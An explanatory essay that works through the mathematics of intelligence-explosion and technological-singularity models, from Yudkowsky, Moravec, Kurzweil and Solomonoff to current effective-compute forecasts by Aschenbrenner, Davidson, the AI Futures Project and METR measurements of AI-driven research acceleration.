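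This reply is strong when the forecast is about intelligent machines, but weaker when it is about Kurzweil's merger of brains and computers, which needs nanotechnology however the software is developed. The routes may also fail together, for example if research money runs out or if intelligence requires something that every approach lacks.

Some factors deserve more attention from researchers than others. In Tadepalli's model, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, while learning everything else would remove 24%. One factor can also dominate the uncertainty in an ordinary product. If H and S are each uncertain by half an order of magnitude and N by three orders, N accounts for about 95% of the variance (the square of the uncertainty). Knowing H and S perfectly would narrow the total uncertainty only from 3.1 orders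 of magnitude to 3.

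## What changes when each gain speeds up the next

The static product of H, S and N leaves out feedback, even if a forecaster knows all three values exactly. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, and machines that think well enough might one day do all the design work themselves. Representing this requires a feedback equation, which is hard to choose because a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself", as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it. A slight change in the equation can make the difference between a loop that levels off and one that reaches infinity within a few years.

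### Two years, one year, six months

In 1996 Yudkowsky asked what would happen if computing speed doubles every two years and AIs take over the research. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes his answer. The first doubling takes the AIs two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of thinking takes them one year, the next takes six months, and so on:

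2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

An endless series of doublings fits into four years. Yudkowsky estimated that computers would match the brain's processing power in 2021, so the series would have ended in 2025.

The series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking and nothing else. By the 21st doubling, the AIs would have one minute to design a faster computer, manufacture it and move into it. If manufacturing added a fixed three months to every doubling, the doubling time would never fall below three months, and growth would settle into a fast but ordinary exponential.

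It also matters that AIs do all the research. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a later essay, Yudkowsky imagines the chip-maker Intel giving its engineers computers from 1998, or computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He thinks it would be badly wrong to expect the older computers to slow progress to its 1998 level, or the newer ones to make it ten times faster. People still do most of the thinking at Intel, and a new computer doesn't make them think faster.

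### Moravec's equations

Moravec's note of 1999 turns the same idea into equations. W is the world's knowledge and V is the speed of computers. He assumes that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, which he writes as

V = exp(W)

where exp(W) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power W. The rest depends on who produces the knowledge. He writes dW/dt for the rate at which W grows.

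If a fixed number of people work at a steady pace without help from computers, dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law.

If computers do all the work, and their output is proportional to their speed, dW/dt = V. Because V = exp(W), the growth of V is then

dV/dt = V × dW/dt = V²

and the solution is V = −1/t. Time in this equation runs through negative numbers towards zero. V is 1 when t is −1, 10 when t is −0.1 and 1,000 when t is −0.001, and it becomes infinite at t = 0.

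Moravec's equation is a smooth version of Yudkowsky's series. One unit of its time is how long people alone would take to multiply V by e, or 2.9 years if they double V every two years. Starting from V = 1, V becomes infinite after 2.9 years, instead of four in Yudkowsky's series. The time is shorter because Moravec's computers benefit from every small improvement at once, while Yudkowsky's AIs get faster only after each full doubling.

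Moravec considers it most realistic that people keep working at their steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. Then dW/dt = 1 + V, and the solution is

V = 1 ÷ (exp(−t) − 1)

This also becomes infinite at t = 0. The table below is calculated from the equation, again assuming that people alone would double computing speed every two years.

| Computers' contribution compared with people's | Progress compared with people alone | Time left until infinity |
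|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01× | 13 years |
| 10% | 1.1× | 7 years |
| Equal | 2× | 2 years |
| 10 times as large | 11× | 3 months |

Seven years before the end, progress is only 10% faster than usual, which would be hard to distinguish from a few good years in the chip industry.

Moravec thought V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic", since innovations don't always multiply and searching a larger body of knowledge may take more computation. He weakened the assumption to see when the infinity would disappear. It remained when he replaced W with its square root, and even with its fourth root, but disappeared when he set V equal to W, which made growth exponential.

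Moravec then tried V = W², which again produced an infinity. This case requires only that the speed of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge; innovations need not multiply one another's effects. With people still contributing, the solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite when t reaches π/2, or about 1.57. He found the cases between V = W and V = W² too hard to analyse.

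### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil starts from the weaker assumption. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, V is proportional to W and the growth of W is proportional to V, so both grow exponentially. To get the double exponential that he sees in the historical data, he adds N, the resources that people devote to computation (not nanotechnology here), and assumes that N grows exponentially too:

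dW/dt = k × N × W

where k is a constant. The percentage growth rate of W is now proportional to N, so every time resources double, the growth rate doubles. W grows double-exponentially, but it is finite at every date.

Taken literally, this equation produces much more acceleration than Kurzweil claims. He expected yearly spending on computation to rise about tenfold between 2005 and 2030. If N rose tenfold, computing power would go from doubling every year to doubling every five weeks. On the curve he fitted to the data, the doubling time is still about ten months in 2032. The growth rate on that curve rises 3.4-fold in a century. For N to explain this, resources would have to grow by only 1.2% a year, but the world economy grew by about 3% a year in the twentieth century. The mechanism fits the historical data only if extra resources have strongly diminishing returns, which the equation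 leaves out.

Sandberg raises a different problem. Kurzweil assumes that resources (N) grow at a steady rate, whatever happens to knowledge (W). But better technology presumably makes the economy richer, which allows more spending on computers. If knowledge raises N at all in this way, the equation has a finite-time singularity. For example, if N is proportional to W⁰·¹, then dW/dt is proportional to W¹·¹, and W becomes infinite in a finite time.

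### The threshold

Sandberg's survey also contains the result that Moravec was looking for. Suppose a quantity x grows according to

dx/dt = r × xᵃ

where r is the initial growth rate and x starts at 1. If a is greater than 1, x becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (r × (a − 1)) years. If a is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, it is slower than exponential. So every power between V = W and V = W² leads to infinity, even 1.000001, though the wait may be very long.

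When x doubles, its percentage growth rate rises by a factor of 2^(a − 1), so the next doubling takes less time by the same factor. As in Yudkowsky's series, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so their sum is finite.

Kurzweil's appendix also considers an equation just beyond the exponential:

dx/dt = x × (1 + ln x)

where ln x is the natural logarithm of x. If x starts at 1, the solution is exp(exp(t) − 1). The appendix prints exp(exp(t)), without the −1, which solves a slightly different equation, but both are double exponentials and finite at every date. Doubling times in this case eventually shrink roughly in the pattern 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, and these have no finite sum.

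The next table compares the equations. In each row, x starts at 1 and initially grows as fast as something that doubles every two years.

| Growth of x is proportional to | x after 10 years | x after 20 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰·⁵ | 7 | 20 | never |
| x | 32 | 1,024 | never |
| x¹·⁰¹ | 34 | 1,300 | 289 years |
| x¹·¹ | 70 | 135,000 | 29 years |
| x² | – | – | 2.9 years |
| x(1 + ln x) | 3 × 10¹³ | 10⁴⁴⁴ | never |

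Whether an equation has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it grows. The double exponential never becomes infinite, but after twenty years it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe by more than 360 orders of magnitude. The equation with x¹·⁰¹ looks like Moore's law for decades before it becomes infinite.

*Why AI may not foom* quotes Yudkowsky's claim that when self-improvement feeds back on itself, it should either "peter out rapidly" or explode. The essay objects that the growth might be an ordinary exponential, like a bank balance, which can be slow. The objection is correct in practice, because when *a* is close to 1, growth stays nearly exponential for so long that the difference doesn't matter. Yudkowsky has a point in strict mathematics, since growth is exactly exponential only if *a* is exactly 1, which would be a coincidence.

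### What Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge disagreed about

In a later discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil objected that exponentially more computation often yields only a linear gain in knowledge. Chess ratings, for example, rise linearly as computation grows exponentially.

In Moravec's equations, if each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount to the pace of discovery, then dW/dt is proportional to ln V instead of V. With V = exp(W), this gives dW/dt = W, so knowledge grows exponentially and computing power double-exponentially. Computing power then no longer becomes infinite in finite time, and it follows the curve that Kurzweil preferred. However, the objection applies equally to Kurzweil's own assumption that V is proportional to W, which would make dW/dt proportional to ln W and growth slower than exponential.

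Kurzweil reached the double exponential by another route. He found it hard to justify a growth rate proportional to knowledge raised to any power above 1, but thought a logarithmic factor was defensible. He argued that if the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises only by a fixed amount, so a network with n users has a value proportional to n × ln n. This is a reasonable account of networks, but it is less clear why the growth of knowledge should follow the same rule, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Sandberg notes that replacing the logarithm with its square gives exp(tan(t)), which is infinite at t = π/2.

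His remaining argument was that infinite knowledge is implausible in a universe with finite matter and energy. That rules out an equation that holds forever, but gives little reason to doubt one that holds only until the middle of this century.

Human population is a useful precedent. For centuries it closely followed a curve of the form C ÷ (T − t), which becomes infinite in the year T. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve and got a date of 13 November 2026. According to Sandberg, population stopped following the curve around 1970. For the start of 2025, the formula gives about 96 billion people, roughly twelve times the real number. Because population could not become infinite, the curve did show in advance that the pattern of growth would have to change.

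Past data can't show which equation will apply to technology in the future. After twenty years, the x¹·⁰¹ equation is less than 30% ahead of a pure exponential, and the computers in historical charts scatter far more widely than that. Kendiukhov (2020) describes a deeper problem in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*. In his model, people do all the engineering until AI reaches their level, and then AI takes over. Until then, the engineers' intelligence is constant, so progress is exponential no matter how strongly intelligence affects it, and data from that period can't show how strong the effect is.

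His example starts with AI at one hundredth of the human level, with its intelligence doubling every eighteen months. It reaches the human level after ten years, and its intelligence becomes infinite a little over two years later. If engineering progress depends only on the logarithm of intelligence, its intelligence never becomes infinite.

Kendiukhov suggests looking for an upward bend before the handover, since AI would probably take over gradually. Under Moravec's mixed equation, progress would be about 10% faster if computers now contributed a tenth as much as people to improving hardware. The computing speed a dollar buys is still growing by about 50% a year, as it was before 2008, so hardware shows no bend so far. However, hardware could also be getting harder to improve, which would hide a contribution from computers.

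### Solomonoff's research community

Unlike most of these equations, an earlier model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff has measurable units. Solomonoff had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI began as a field. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) imagined a time when a machine could do the work of a computer scientist, and asked how quickly such machines would then speed up their own improvement.

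Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let x be how much computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1. R is the rate of spending on machines. If R = 1, one year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research ability as the whole human community has. The model has two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

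The first describes spending turning into machine researchers. The second describes researchers making computers cheaper, so that a community twice as large halves prices in half the time. In 1985 the price of computing was halving about every four years, which makes A equal to ln 2 ÷ 4, or 0.173. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A × (c² − 1) ÷ 2 + R

Because of the c², the community becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff gives 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 for R = 0.1 and 21.51 for R = 0.01, so cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred delays the outcome by only about 17 years. Solving the equation again gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so his figures are all about a tenth of a year too high.

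He chose R = 0.1 for his forecast. He guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 forty years later. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the community, would then cost $100 million, and he assumed spending of $10 million a year. For comparison, the last column below shows the results if prices keep halving every four years however many researchers there are.

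| Years after the start | Community with feedback | Community without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 9.8 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 10.9 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 11.0 | infinite | 4.3 |

For the first five years the feedback makes almost no difference. It then makes the community grow from ten to a hundred times its original size in little more than a year. By that point the price of computers would be halving every two weeks.

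Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near the end. He thought the weakest assumption was that prices would keep falling exponentially, because this had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. Still, he thought it very likely that growth would reach a factor of at least 100.

Solomonoff's forecast for hardware was good. At the price of the 2026 graphics card in the earlier comparison, $10,000 buys about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, more than twice Carlsmith's estimate for a brain. The main uncertainty was the software. Solomonoff thought a general theory of problem solving might take one to fifty years, and human-level machines would follow some years later.

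The budget Solomonoff assumed was far too low. Anthropic is now spending on computing at a rate of about $40 billion a year, which would make R about 400, and the model would then reach infinity about three months after machines can do a computer scientist's work. Even someone who expects a very fast takeoff should doubt this result, because it assumes that a community a hundred times as large makes computers cheaper a hundred times as fast, without running out of good ideas. If anything, Solomonoff expected too much from added capacity. He suggested in an afterthought that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, since its parts could share ideas better than two scientists can.

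### When ideas get harder to find

The usual objection to all these models is that improvements get harder. The novelist Ramez Naam made this objection in two 2014 essays, which Gwern quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam's example is computational chemistry, which remains difficult although a dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing as in the 1950s. The computation required grows at least with the square of the molecule's size. If designing a mind is like this, he argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

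The 70% comes from dividing the square root of 2 by 2, and it doesn't fit Naam's example. In it, a team with an intelligence of 1 has built an AI with an intelligence of 2. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, an AI that can do twice as much work should be able to build one with an intelligence of 2 × √2, or 2.83. Naam's second essay uses a rule like this. Successive AIs then have intelligences of 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and approach a ceiling of 4.

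Even the ceiling depends on each AI starting from nothing and working for the same length of time. If the AIs build on earlier work and the difficulty is the same, intelligence rises by a fixed amount each year. Naam's main conclusion still holds, because steady growth isn't a runaway either.

We can compare this argument with Yudkowsky's series by supposing that each doubling takes q times as much research as the one before. The researchers run on the technology they are improving, so they work twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes q ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

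Yudkowsky's series has q = 1, meaning that improvements never get harder. Naam's square law has q = 4, since twice the intelligence takes four times the work, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Doubling times shrink and add up to a finite total if q is below 2, but lengthen if q is above 2, even though the researchers keep getting faster.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Sceptics often cite this as a reason not to expect a singularity, and it does show that exponential progress has needed a growing research effort.

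But research effort has grown much more slowly than chips have improved. At one doubling every two years, components per chip doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. That makes q about 1.14, well below 2. If we use this value in Yudkowsky's series, each doubling takes 57% as long as the last, and the measured decline in research productivity delays the infinity by about eight months, from 4 years to 4.7.

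This result assumes that AI does all of the research and that denser chips make that AI think proportionally faster, so it is much less alarming than it sounds. Chip research also needs laboratories, machine tools and test production, and the previous section's formulas apply to everything that faster thinking can't shorten. However, the chip data show that diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion unless the returns diminish by a large amount.

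Gwern raises a different objection to Naam's argument. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of a problem that quickly becomes impossible as cities are added, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one. Gwern adds that Naam assumes fixed hardware, whereas a capable AI could get more computers, and that a small advantage in ability can have large consequences.

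The route example is a good answer to the claim that hard problems are a barrier, but it doesn't show that returns stay high. After the first good approximation, more computing power can shorten the route by at most 0.0474%. The stronger reply is to add more hardware, but the argument then depends on money and factories rather than software.

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the philosophers and AI researchers who defend the hypothesis have not supported their growth assumptions well enough. On the present evidence this criticism is fair, because the value of q for chips comes from decades of records, while predicting an intelligence explosion requires a value for intelligence, which nobody has. Even Hertling (2014), in his friendly rebuttal to Naam, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, compared the question to estimating the number of alien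 civilizations from probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

### How long one cycle takes

A loop that amplifies itself can still be slow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 further neutrons. The reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to watch it for 28 minutes and then shut it down. It was this slow because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and without them the average would have been below 1. If immediate neutrons alone had produced the same average, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

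Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean this as an argument by analogy, since uranium can't plan its way around an obstacle and an AI might. He uses k for the return on intelligence invested in gaining more intelligence. The process fizzles out if k is below 1, and resembles the world economy's long, roughly exponential growth if k is slightly above 1. He argues that k is far above 1, partly because human evolution did not take longer and longer to produce each large gain in intelligence. He admits that his short version of this argument is "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution's difficulty in finding better brains may also be weak evidence of how hard it is for an engineer to find better programs.

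Forethought's work on intelligence explosions divides the feedback for AI into three loops with very different delays. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, which developers can use once they have tested them and trained a new system. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which manufacturers then have to put into production. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories to make more chips. The software loop could start first and run fastest because it needs no new equipment. It might also run out of good ideas soonest, because every task will always need some computation.

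### Whether AI research sustains itself yet

Everyone who writes software with the help of AI is part of some feedback loop, so the existence of loops proves very little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a stricter test, self-sustaining acceleration, which it defines as a state in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power for training. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, says it wants to know whether to expect the rapid growth of recent years to accelerate further.

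Past progress can't show whether AI already passes this test, because the outside inputs have been growing very quickly. The world's stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than a threefold increase each year, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Investors pay for this increase. Like the N in Kurzweil's equation, it pushes growth up from outside.

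The paper, by nine economists, works out the condition for each of several models using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in a result when an input changes by 1%. According to the paper, fully automating AI research is not sufficient, though some people have treated it as if it were. The q in the previous calculation shows why. If each doubling needs more than twice as much research as the last, even an all-AI workforce will slow down.

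METR has tried to measure part of the software loop using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy in the shortest time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It based this figure on interviews with two of the most active contributors and on an AI model's own estimate.

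A 33-fold speed-up equals about 350 gains of 1%. If each gain took the same amount of work, the whole improvement took only about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of one person's work, averaging about 1,100 hours per doubling. To estimate q, however, we would need to know how much more work the last doubling took than the first, which we can't tell from an average.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. Agents have made only small contributions so far. The test was hard because people had already found the improvements behind 78 records, and an agent that would have done well at the beginning might find nothing by then.

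*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps to improve an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. The robot may clear those branches in an afternoon, causing a large jump in the harvest. If the next robot reaches no higher, the jump happens only once, and people have to pick the remaining apples at their old speed. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each generation of AI would have to find enough improvements that the previous one couldn't, without extra people or chips, to produce the next generation in less time than it took to produce itself.

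## How current AI forecasts use the same arithmetic

Most current forecasters start with effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, before they add any feedback. This is the same H × S formula, except that algorithmic efficiency replaces brain reverse engineering. Nanotechnology is mostly absent from these forecasts.

Suppose the computation used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured, and better algorithms triple what each unit of computation achieves every year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, or about 50,000-fold in four years.

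The 3 for algorithms is far less certain than the 5 for computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency at about 6-fold, but its estimates range from 1 to 50. If the factor is 1, algorithms contribute nothing, and four years bring only the 625-fold growth in computation. If it is 50, the four-year total is 250⁴, or about 4 billion. At 15-fold growth a year, getting from the lower total to the higher one would take nearly six years, longer than the four years the forecast covers.

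### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers pick a test score and compare how much computation an old and a new method need to reach it. If the computation needed for a fixed score halves every year, effective compute doubles every year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the score of AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, and found that later networks could match it with 1/44 of the computation. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) fitted a curve to many image-recognition systems and found a faster rate of improvement. The table converts the published results into yearly gains.

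| What researchers compared | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at AlexNet's score (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7× | – |
| Image recognition, many systems (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 2.5× | 1.4 to 10 |
| Language models (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 2.7× | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Many tests, most capable models (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 6× | 1 to 50 |
| Many tests, most efficient models (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 9× | 3 to 40 |

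The last two rows have wide ranges because of how the paper separates the effect of algorithms from that of computation. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models, each with only four models trained by a single recipe at several sizes, to measure how much extra computation improves capability within a family. It then attributes the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Two of the families give yearly gains of 5 and 4. The third gives 20 because extra computation helped those models less, so more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms. The researchers are suspicious of the third result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

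Catch-up progress, which reduces the computation needed for an existing capability, differs from frontier progress, which extends what the largest computing budget can achieve. In the Rosetta Stone data, the computation needed to reach a given capability fell to about a sixth of its previous level each year. A developer with a constant computing budget would have gained about 0.3 points a year on the paper's scale, while the best models gained 0.55 with growing budgets. Algorithms therefore account for a little over half of the progress at the frontier.

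Catch-up figures can overstate or understate progress. A later developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the small model's total then omits the large model's computation. The Rosetta Stone paper excludes distilled models for this reason. On the other hand, Hernandez and Brown point out that when a new method first makes an ability possible, the old method might have needed an enormous amount of computation to match it. A comparison at an old score misses that gain, so they think 44 may be a serious underestimate.

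### Aschenbrenner's sum

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought this arithmetic to a wide audience in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Aschenbrenner adds orders of magnitude instead of multiplying factors. Computing contributes about half an order of magnitude a year and algorithms another half, so effective compute grows roughly tenfold each year.

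He estimated that going from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 took 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and that AI went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in that time. He expected about five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, and argued that a second jump of the same size could produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher.

Growth of one order of magnitude a year for four years gives four orders, though, not five. His best guess is that algorithms will contribute two, so reaching five requires computing to grow a thousandfold, which he calls plausible, rather than the hundredfold he considers very likely. So far computing has followed the slower trend. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 12 to 60 times as much computation as his estimates for GPT-4, and growth of half an order a year would give about 15 times.

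Aschenbrenner adds a third term, "unhobbling", which means removing limits that stop people from using abilities a trained model may already have. Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers can improve its results on mathematical problems more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would. Giving it tools, a longer context window or more time to think can also help.

He concedes that these gains are hard to put on the same scale as the others. A method worth a factor of ten in mathematics may be worth almost nothing for recalling a date, so it has no single multiplier. He leaves unhobbling out of the five orders and treats it as an extra.

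The weakest part of the argument is the threshold. Aschenbrenner has estimates for computation and efficiency, but he sets the threshold by comparing models with schoolchildren, a comparison he admits is flawed. A reader could accept all five orders of magnitude and still doubt that they would turn a model that works like a good student into one that works like a good researcher, since nobody knows how much effective compute that would take.

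### Davidson puts the threshold on the scale

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, had already tried to give that distance a length. His product has three factors:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Tom Davidson wanted to know how long AI would take to go from doing a fifth of the mental tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value, to doing all of them. He guessed that with the algorithms of 2020, training an AI to do a fifth of the tasks would take 10³² operations, and training one to do all of them would take 10³⁶.

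Four orders of magnitude at half an order a year take eight years. In his full simulation, AI does more and more of the research, and the step takes about five years. When he ran the simulation many times with different assumptions, the median was three years.

Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for four orders of magnitude is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which makes five orders. In people, a brain 10% larger goes with about 5 extra IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", Davidson calculated that a brain ten times larger would gain 120 points, which suggests one or two orders. He considers anything from one to eight possible. In his summary, he mistakenly says that a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations and a threshold of 10³⁶ limit the gap to 7.5 orders, when the correct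 figure is 11.5.

By Carlsmith's estimate, a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ in its first thirty years. Davidson's upper threshold of 10³⁶ is about a trillion times as much. If the right threshold had been those thirty years of computation, GPT-4 would already have passed it.

The next table applies Davidson's two thresholds to Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations in mid-2025. It assumes that training computation keeps growing 5 times a year and that AI doesn't speed up research. Only the rate of efficiency differs between the rows.

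| Efficiency gain per year | Grok 4 in 2020 terms | A fifth of tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Davidson's assumption) | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2031 | 2036 |
| 3× | 1 × 10²⁹ | End of 2027 | 2031 |
| 6× | 4 × 10³⁰ | 2026 | 2029 |

A higher rate of efficiency raises both the starting point and the growth afterwards. If Davidson's upper threshold is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the middle row's final date moves by only two and a half years. But the dates depend on fivefold growth continuing. To meet the first row's date of 2036, somebody would have to pay for a training run 26 million times larger than Grok 4's.

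Davidson's product also leaves out data. Developers may run short of good text and practice problems even while computing and algorithms improve, and none of the three factors would reflect that shortage.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the same product but has changed how it sets the threshold. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group at first estimated the effective compute this requires using METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate.

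By August 2026 the group was unhappy with this method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the threshold. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up that company's programmers.

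The simplest form of the speed-up method needs only three estimates. In figures published on the AI Futures Project's blog, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so the gain is the speed-up minus 1. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

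The result depends heavily on the current speed-up. If it is 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers possible, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030. If it is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, it gives the autumn of 2027.

A reader objected in a comment on the post that speeding up human programmers, by any amount, doesn't show that AI can work without them. This is a good objection to the simple calculation. The full model partly addresses it by estimating the share of coding tasks AI can do by itself and deriving the speed-up from that.

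The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. All these forecasts multiply computation by efficiency, but they differ mainly in what the forecasters think AI is already contributing and how much more it has to do.

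### Whether the two factors are independent

Multiplying the 5 by the 3 is valid only if efficiency would have improved just as fast with less computation. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements help mainly in large training runs. Because budgets have grown at a steady exponential rate, much of the apparent yearly progress in algorithms may come from spending more.

Suppose efficiency (S) triples each year only because computation (H) grows fivefold, so that S is proportional to H⁰·⁶⁸. If a shortage of money or chips slows the growth of computation to a doubling each year, efficiency will grow only 1.6-fold a year. Effective compute will then grow about 100-fold in four years, compared with the roughly 1,300-fold a forecaster would predict by assuming that efficiency still triples each year.

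*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the plain product misspecified for this reason, and offers an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability, C, is the square of the smaller of two numbers: A, the quality of the algorithms, and T, the computation used for training. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. If automated researchers then make the algorithms a thousand times better, C doesn't change, because T is still 100. If the developers then get ten times as much computation, C rises a hundredfold. The breakthrough in algorithms would therefore not increase capability until somebody built more data centres.

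The paper also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large budgets because they had large budgets. If computing stopped growing, they might look for methods that work well at a fixed size, and efficiency gains wouldn't have to slow as much as in the example above. In Davidson's simulation, a shortage of computation for experiments can also slow software progress.

### Whether effective compute predicts what AI can do

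Effective compute is hard to test as a predictor of capability because it already depends on some measure of capability. To measure efficiency, researchers must first decide when two models are equally capable. Many forecasters now use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale, but checking effective compute against this index is partly circular. The AI Futures Model assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. In August 2026 it put the best models at 161, with the index rising by 15 points a year. The AI Futures Project itself says that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

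A better test of the index is to predict a result that wasn't used to calculate either quantity. The Rosetta Stone researchers, whose method the index uses, compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons. The scores explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The researchers extended the trend to forecast a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

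That is a strong correlation, but METR's tasks are also tests with clear right answers. A single score also hides differences between companies' models. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall score predicted and worse on a test that used images. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most useful in AI research are becoming harder to measure.

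METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, though it called that share very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing was not the reason.

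This result is hard to explain by simply multiplying the two growth rates. If computing grows 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. Progress 1.9 times as fast would require 2.24. If computing still supplies 0.7 of that, algorithms must supply 1.54, so efficiency would have to improve 34 times a year instead of 3. Anthropic's researchers may be achieving that with AI's help. The straight line relating the index to effective compute may also have become steeper, perhaps because newer methods train models on the kinds of easily checked tasks that the index contains. In that case, a rise in the index would no longer be a good measure of growth in effective compute.

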